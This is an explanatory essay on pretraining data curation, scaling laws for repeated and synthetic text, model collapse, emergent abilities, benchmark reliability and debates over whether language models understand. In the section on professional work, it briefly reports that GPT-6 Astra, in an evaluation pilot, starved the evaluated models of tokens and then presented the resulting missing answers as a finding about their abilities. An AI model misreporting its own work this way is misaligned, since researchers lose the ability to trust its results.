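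Because the web is so large, most pipelines use fixed rules and small classifiers to turn its pages into training text. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, instead gave a language model the raw HTML and a written description of useful training text. The model turned each page into training text or discarded it. From the same pool of pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the method behind DCLM, a widely used dataset from 2024. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also reached a loss up to 12.9 percent lower on the new text, measured in bits per byte. A large model is too expensive to run on the whole web, so Liang trained a chain of small, fast models to imitate it. The chain matched the large model's decision to keep or discard a page 94.6 percent of the time.

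### From 25 trillion tokens to a training mixture

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the later steps in Datakit, the Marin project's data pipeline. Datakit starts with 152 open datasets, which together hold 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from a few large collections, and many datasets contain the same web pages.

The pipeline therefore searches for duplicates across all the datasets at once. A program can find exact copies by comparing short fingerprints computed from each document. Finding near copies, such as one article on two sites with different dates, requires comparing the word sequences that documents share. Datakit removed 2.33 billion documents (12 percent of the total) containing 2.13 trillion tokens (8 percent), so the duplicates were shorter than average.

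The next step, decontamination, removes the answers to benchmarks so that a model can't memorize them. Benchmarks are the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Datakit discards every document that shares a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the total. Sequences of 13 words rarely match by chance, but the check will miss a reworded or translated question.

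Datakit then sorts the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The training mixture assigns each of the resulting 200 groups a weight that determines how often training draws from it. Testing many mixtures at full size is impractical, so Marin's developers trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. They then fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the weights and used its predictions to set the final mixture.

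This method assumes that a mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one. That may not hold, because a small set of excellent documents can supply fresh text throughout a short run but must be repeated many times in a long one. The mixture also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since text that improves none of them gets little weight. Developers can still adjust the mixture during training, and Dial's chart of the 535-billion-parameter Marin run marks two such changes.

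### What filtering gains at equal compute

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of text quality by training models of the same design on different datasets. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, so they all used the same compute. Two of the training sets came from FineWeb, a large web dataset whose documents are scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the model trained on documents scoring 0 or 1 got 8.83 out of 100, the model trained on documents scoring 4 or 5 got 11.82, and the model trained on DCLM, another web dataset, got 13.77.

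The differences are much larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds, which was 0.16 to 0.49 points. But the FineWeb comparison is between the best and worst documents, so the gain over unfiltered text is probably smaller than 3 points.

Strict filtering also uses up the supply faster. Dimakis, Carmon and colleagues (2024) built DCLM from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, so researchers can compare filters on the same material. A filter that keeps only a small part of such a pool may leave too little text for a training run of 20 trillion tokens, even if it is ideal for a run of 21 billion.

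### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training. It also allows for several passes over the same text, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. The study gave an 80 percent chance that language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

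Epoch's previous forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings led Epoch to revise it. Carefully filtered web text turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times without much loss of quality, which added a further factor of two to five.

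The stock of text runs out because training sets grow much faster than the web. In 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported estimates from Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, that internet data grew by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years, and that AI training data grew by 200 percent a year, which triples it annually.

The date also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to last until 2028 if developers followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, until 2027 at five times that ratio, and until 2025 at a hundred times that ratio.

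By December 2026, no developer that publishes its figures had come close to using the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. Held gives a range of 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open models, the top of which is about 13 percent of the stock. If training sets had kept growing from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 at Epoch's rate of 3.7 times a year, they would have reached 300 trillion at about the end of 2026. Developers who publish their figures may have had less compute than the forecast assumed, or the best text may have run short earlier and the rest was not worth the compute. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and closed developers may have used far more tokens.

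Some kinds of text are already scarce. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Developers are also looking for human text beyond ordinary web pages. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes a dataset of 3 trillion tokens from PDF files. The project had to download 303 million of the files again but retrieved only 162 million of them, partly because many old links were dead. AI companies have bought used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books", 2026).

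### What a repeated token is worth

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. If a collection has U distinct tokens and the model makes R passes over it, their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

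effective tokens = U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/c))]

The constant c limits how much repetition can add. If c is 15, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much fresh text.

In this formula, another pass can become useless but never harmful. Real models can overfit, which means that they memorize details of the training text and get worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

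L = E + A / N^α + B / (R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

The last term grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters N to distinct tokens. P is a constant that depends on how the developers train the model. A more detailed version gives the penalty its own exponents.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by following their advice. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, each formula recommends a different model:

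| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, detailed version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The winning model was trained on less than one token per parameter, so this is an extreme case of having too much compute for the available text. It still shows that using spare compute to train a larger model can work better than making more passes over the same text.

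Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by comparing each run with runs on fresh text. If a model's loss after R passes equals the loss from one pass over V tokens of fresh text, the average value of a repeated token is

η = (V − U) / (R × U − U)

Suppose a model makes four passes over a billion tokens and does as well as it would have on 3.1 billion fresh ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens were then worth 2.1 billion, so η is 0.7. In the main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

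2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. The extra loss from repeating text instead of using fresh text depended almost entirely on (R − 1) × N / U, the ratio in the penalty above. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

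Training on each part of the collection several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Computer code could also be repeated fewer times than prose before performance suffered, probably because code is more predictable and contains less new information per token.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the form of the 2023 formula but let its limit vary:

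c = K × (U / N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

K is another fitted constant. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, c is about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Qin and colleagues conclude by extrapolation that the rule of four passes holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near that ratio, and that larger models should make fewer passes.

The formula from Qin and colleagues makes repetition less valuable when there is more text per parameter, while Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method, which estimates the value of repeated tokens from a fitted curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the number of tokens. When Chai and Xiong applied that method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. Their direct measurements seem more reliable on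 this point, but they trained without weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned.

Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorization harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million distinct tokens and lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 nats with strong weight decay and matching changes to the other settings. Adding a training objective that hides random input tokens lowered the loss a little further, about as much as having 1.3 times the distinct text would.

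Developers can also stop a run before it overfits. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fit their formula to the lowest loss during a run instead of the final one:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training tokens including repeats, and c is another fitted constant. The three parts of h describe a model that is too small, has trained too little or has too little distinct text for its size. The formula can also account for the price of data. As text gets more expensive, the best choice under the formula is to buy less and repeat it more often.

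The 2026 studies agree that a second pass over the training data does little harm, but they trained only small models, with at most 2.2 billion parameters. Any estimate of how many passes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can make is an extrapolation.

### Text that models write or rewrite

Another way to stretch a collection is to have a model rewrite it. Niklaus and colleagues asked small models to turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. They then trained new models on equal parts of rewritten and original text, with the same 21 billion tokens as in their filtering experiment:

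| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality web text only | 11.82 |
| High-quality web text and low-quality pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |
| High-quality web text and high-quality pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| High-quality web text and pages rewritten as tables | 17.18 |

Rewriting made poor pages useful, since replacing half of the good text with rewritten bad text raised the score. The rewriting model did not need to be large. With the mathematics format, a model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.31, and one with 27 billion gave 14.76. The table row used SmolLM2, which had been the best of six model families for rewriting, while the tutorial rows used a different model.

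Part of the gain may come from the format of the benchmarks. The instruction for tables also asks for a question and answer about each table, and the table format raised the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, by 18.72 points over DCLM. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, the table format scored lower than DCLM, 7.66 against 9.25. The rewritten text contained slightly fewer exact matches with benchmark questions than the original web pages, but rewording would hide such matches anyway.

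Qin and colleagues are less optimistic about rewriting. They used the same kinds of formats but measured loss on ordinary text. They estimate from a fitted formula that rewriting can add at most about 0.7 times the original collection for a 600-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, while repetition can add four times. They expect rewriting to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Niklaus and colleagues, by contrast, found gains of about five points at four model sizes up to 6.2 billion parameters. Both results can be right, because text written as exercises may improve answers to questions without making a model better at predicting ordinary web pages.

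Rewriting also takes compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the new text took 27 percent of the total GPU time for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 percent for one with 1.1 billion. These models did better than models trained repeatedly on the original text, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

### When models learn from their own output

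If each new model learns only from text written by the previous one, quality declines with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 tokens of human text, and a model that learns by counting trains on a sample of 1,000 tokens. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, the model never produces the word, and no later generation can learn it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many facts and phrases that are much rarer than one in 1,000 tokens. *Context Collapse*, a 2026 survey of this research, describes the same pattern in trained models, in which rare events vanish and the output becomes less varied.

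Collapse is inevitable when models train exclusively on model-written text, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). But developers can avoid it under certain conditions:

- They add model-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. The human text keeps the rare cases available to every generation.
- The share of human text is large enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that small, fixed shares have not been sufficient and calculates that the necessary amount is greater than earlier work implied.
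- They have an independent way to check the new text, such as known answers to mathematics problems. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which training on model-written text kept improving results when such a check was available.

The experiments on rewriting meet the first condition, and the rewriting models always start from an existing document instead of their own earlier output. Models trained only on rewritten text scored lower than those trained on the mixture (12.32 against 14.30 for tutorials). There were also signs that rewriting reduced the variety of the text. Of 10,000 mathematics problems that Niklaus and colleagues collected from the model Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the word "Problem". SmolLM2 followed the instructions less reliably but wrote more varied text, and models trained on its text scored higher.

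*Context Collapse* also cites a mathematical result showing that even 0.1 percent of model-written text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Such a limit would appear only with a great deal of data, so it does not contradict the gains at 21 billion tokens. Whether it affects training sets of tens of trillions of tokens is an open question.

These safeguards are hardest to apply to new web crawls. *SynthSentry* points out that they assume developers control how the text is produced, know which model wrote it, or have labels for it. Web pages usually carry no such label, so developers who add recent pages to a training set can't be sure how much of the text came from people.

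## What better prediction has meant for abilities

Developers gather and filter trillions of tokens to lower a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting ordinary text. But people use models for tasks such as translating, programming and proving theorems. A score is the result of one test under one scoring rule, and the same answers can get very different scores under different rules. General ability is how well a model would do across many tasks, including ones nobody has tried. Researchers can only estimate it by combining scores.

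A combined score can hide differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed 164 to 167.

Loss is a good guide to scores among models that share the same training text, tokenizer and design. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared such transformers at different sizes, trained on different amounts of that text. Models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. Loss is a less reliable guide when models differ in text, tokenizer or design, as the experiments with rewritten training text suggest.

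### Learning a task from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model separately for each task, with thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 performed without fine-tuning. In the zero-shot condition, the model got only an instruction. In the one-shot condition, it also got one worked example, and in the few-shot condition, it got as many as would fit in its context, typically 10 to 100.

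The model's parameters stay the same in all three conditions, because the examples are just earlier text. A few-shot prompt for translation could list English words with their French equivalents and end with an untranslated English word. The most probable continuation is then the French translation of that word. This use of the context is called in-context learning, and induction heads are one of its mechanisms.

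| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge), percent correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), F1 score | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

GPT-3's few-shot result on TriviaQA set a record for models that answer without looking anything up, including those fine-tuned for the task. A year earlier, GPT-2 had reached only 55 on CoQA by F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, add three-digit numbers, and use a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, so larger models gained more from examples.

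GPT-3 was the first large demonstration that next-token training produces a model that can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. But web text contains translations, quizzes and worked sums, so few of the tasks were of a new kind. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes one it met in training. They also found that some test questions had leaked into the training text, though this had little effect on most scores.

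### Abilities that appear suddenly

On most tasks, GPT-3's scores grew fairly smoothly with size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of exceptions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the trend in the smaller models. As model size increases, scores stay close to guessing and then climb steeply. The table gives the size at which some of these abilities appeared.

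| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with 4 or 5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its decoder-only design or next-token training was the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a given word. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the design had not been the obstacle.

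Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, while Chinchilla did well with 70 billion and similar compute. Better data could also lower the threshold.

### How smooth progress can look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument that a model's chance of getting a step right can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays flat and then rises sharply. When they replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

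Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is the product of the ten tokens' probabilities. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, this is the same as

P(whole answer) = e^(−10 × average loss per token)

In the table below, the loss on these tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The per-token column gives e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gives the correct next token.

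| Compute | Loss per token | Probability per token | Probability of whole answer | Expected correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% | 74 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% | 121 |

The loss and the probability per token change gradually. But a researcher who tests the models on 200 questions would see almost no correct answers from the first three, then a rise to 61 percent over the next three. Partial credit for each correct token would have shown progress from the beginning.

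Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores had not improved.

### Jumps that remain

Long answers can't explain all the sudden jumps in scores, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, because some of the tests are multiple choice and need only one token. On these tests, an answer counts as right only if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.25, raising the correct one from 0.10 to 0.24 doesn't change the score, but a further rise to 0.26 turns a wrong answer into a right one. The score on a single question therefore jumps, but for the average over a whole test to jump, the correct option must become the most likely one on many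 questions at about the same model size.

Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring, so they proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. This would explain why Chinchilla could match a much larger model on MMLU. However, a loss threshold does not explain why an ability appears when it does, and they found thresholds only on certain tasks.

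One possible cause of sudden jumps in ability is that some problems need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, however its answers are scored. The paper calls this a very strong argument against treating emergence as an illusion. The result proves that real thresholds can exist, but the problem is artificial, and the jumps Wei and colleagues collected may have a different cause.

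Other evidence comes from small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and attributes them to a reorganization inside the network. The jump that accompanies induction heads during training also appears in the loss. But neither change is the same as a useful ability that appears only above a certain model size.

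The scoring critique thus explains many of the published jumps, but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. For addition, the all-or-nothing score is arguably the right one, because a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. Someone who needs correct sums would notice little improvement between the first three models in the table, even if their loss fell smoothly.

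### What post-training adds

The 2020 and 2022 results came mostly from pretrained models that only continued text. Current models have also had extensive post-training, so their scores don't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

Fine-tuning on instructions teaches a model to carry out a request instead of continuing it. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, this fine-tuning made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got it to work in much smaller encoder-decoder models, so the model size needed also depended on the method.

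In reinforcement learning, a program gives the model a problem whose answer the program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Because training rewards success instead of prediction of the next word in a human text, it can strengthen methods that are rare in human texts. It still depends on pretraining, because a model that fails every attempt has no successes to reinforce. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the multi-step problem solving of recent models to large-scale reinforcement learning combined with search during use.

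*GPT-6 Astra* presents OpenAI's model as the result of years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That score reflects all of this work, and a loss curve would not have predicted it.

The software around a model also contributes to its abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, executes the model's tool calls, stores intermediate results and runs the model again until the task is finished.

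### Reasoning in steps

A model that must answer 47 × 36 immediately has to find the first digit of 1,692 in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out the steps, it can calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two results, which are now part of its input. Writing the steps allows more sequential computation than a single pass does.

In the studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed, prompting a model to write intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, worked better than prompting it for a direct answer only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Much smaller models benefited when they were fine-tuned to write intermediate results, which improved their addition of eight-digit numbers starting at 40 million parameters. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for a much smaller model size on a narrow task.

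More steps also mean more chances for mistakes. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, it gets the whole solution right 82 percent of the time, unless it finds and corrects its errors. Reinforcement learning rewards such corrections when they lead to the right answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. In the strictest score, a model tries each question four times and passes a group only if all 16 answers are correct. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0 percent without reasoning tokens and 44.7 percent with a large allowance of them. The parameters were the same both times, so the gain came from computation during use, although the model had learned during training how to use those tokens.

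More reasoning effort helped most on questions that a model can work through in writing. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its score on mathematics and symbol manipulation rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, while its score on questions about images rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. For a few models, including Gemini 4 Neon, more effort made almost no difference overall.

### Proofs of open problems

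OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-open mathematics problems. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention that the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has been formalized in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

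Mathematics suits these models because one correct proof is enough. If a model finds a proof in 1 percent of its attempts and a program can recognize a correct one, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed. The same model would be useless for a task in which nobody can check the result and every attempt has to be right.

### Reliability across repeated tries

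In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 answers in a group had to be correct.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

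The last column raises the single-try score to the 16th power. The actual results are much better because a model's failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could help only with the inconsistent half.

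Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so these figures are not error rates for easy questions in general. The selection also favored people, because it excluded questions that fewer than three of four raters had solved. Even so, single human raters scored 90.8 percent on a quarter of the questions, below the best models' results on one try. Nobody asked the raters to answer each question 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8 percent.

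About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, which have little to do with predicting text. The nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict measure for groups without images. Arithmetic, a standard example of failure in 2020, is no longer a serious problem for them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent in the mathematics and symbol manipulation category.

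One type of error does seem connected to training on text. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

### Professional work

Tests of professional work usually require a finished product that meets many criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these products from an employee.

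In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

A second round in November tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

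Scores on other demanding tests are also low. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12 percent on specialist tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built on projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5, which has since had two successors, met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks. Requiring a model to meet every criterion is as strict as exact-match scoring of long answers. A model with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all of them only about 1 percent of the time. Scores of this kind can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

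Learning from experience may be a separate weakness. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly while keeping their own notes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence by July 2026 that they improved. In few-shot learning the prompt contains solved examples, but in the game the models had to find out for themselves what worked, and they tried only a small part of the available strategies. They still struggled when Epoch AI gave them a detailed strategy guide, so poor exploration was not the only cause.

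## What it would mean for a language model to understand

Language models pass many tests that people pass only if they understand the subject, but researchers disagree about whether the models understand anything. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the dispute is about the word "understand", which people use for at least four claims:

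- Competence: the model uses words appropriately and draws the inferences a good speaker would.
- Reference: its words are about things, so that "Paris" in its output names the city.
- Internal model: it represents how some part of the world works and uses this to produce answers.
- Conscious comprehension: it experiences grasping a meaning, as people do.

These claims can come apart. A chess program has an internal model of the board, but hardly anyone thinks it experiences the game.

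### Who claims what

The least disputed claim is that language models are competent. Even *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) calls the models' skill at writing fluent and informative text unquestionable. Some linguists deny that models are competent, because models lack the "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" that these linguists' theories require. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) replies that these standards beg the question, and that models are imperfect tools because they model only language.

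The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that a chain of communication outside the speaker's mind determines what words refer to, which would let a model's words refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words refer.

Researchers are just as divided over internal models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models form concepts, connect them into facts and sometimes find the principle behind them. AI researcher Yann LeCun held in 2022 that models that generate text token by token cannot have world models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other positions. Yildirim and Paul say models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections good enough for useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues hold that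 models don't know anything in the human sense.

None of these works claims that language models understand language consciously, but van Duijn and colleagues report that a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. They add that there is no agreed measure of consciousness. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that understanding language doesn't require consciousness. If so, a model's lack of consciousness would not settle the other claims about its understanding.

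People who disagree about whether language models understand are often arguing about different claims. In 2019 Google wrote of BERT's "ability to understand the intent behind your search", and its evidence was better search results. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller quoted this as an example of misleading language. They used "understand" to mean working out what a speaker wants to communicate, and better search results are not evidence of that.

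### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window. It always concerns something outside language, though this can be as abstract as a bank account. Meaning is then a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. Understanding an expression means finding the intent that goes with it. From these definitions they argue as follows:

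1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot give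 useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's replies all along. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

The setup guarantees that the octopus can't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. The claim that it would also fail with the bear is a prediction about behavior, and it has held up badly. An octopus that had read trillions of words would have come across plenty of advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly have new things to communicate and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But this assumes that memorizing replies is the only alternative to learning meaning in their sense. They expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which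 a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. Van Duijn and colleagues report that current models can pass the Turing test.

Current models are not a clear counterexample, though, because the second premise covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that other data could teach some meaning. Their example is Java programs with unit tests. The tests pair inputs with correct outputs, which gives partial grounding to a learner that can interpret them. Post-training in which the model's code is run and tested supplies similar information. The argument applies much more directly to models that have only been pretrained than to assistants and agents.

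### The Chinese room and the stochastic parrot

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and sends back fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning.

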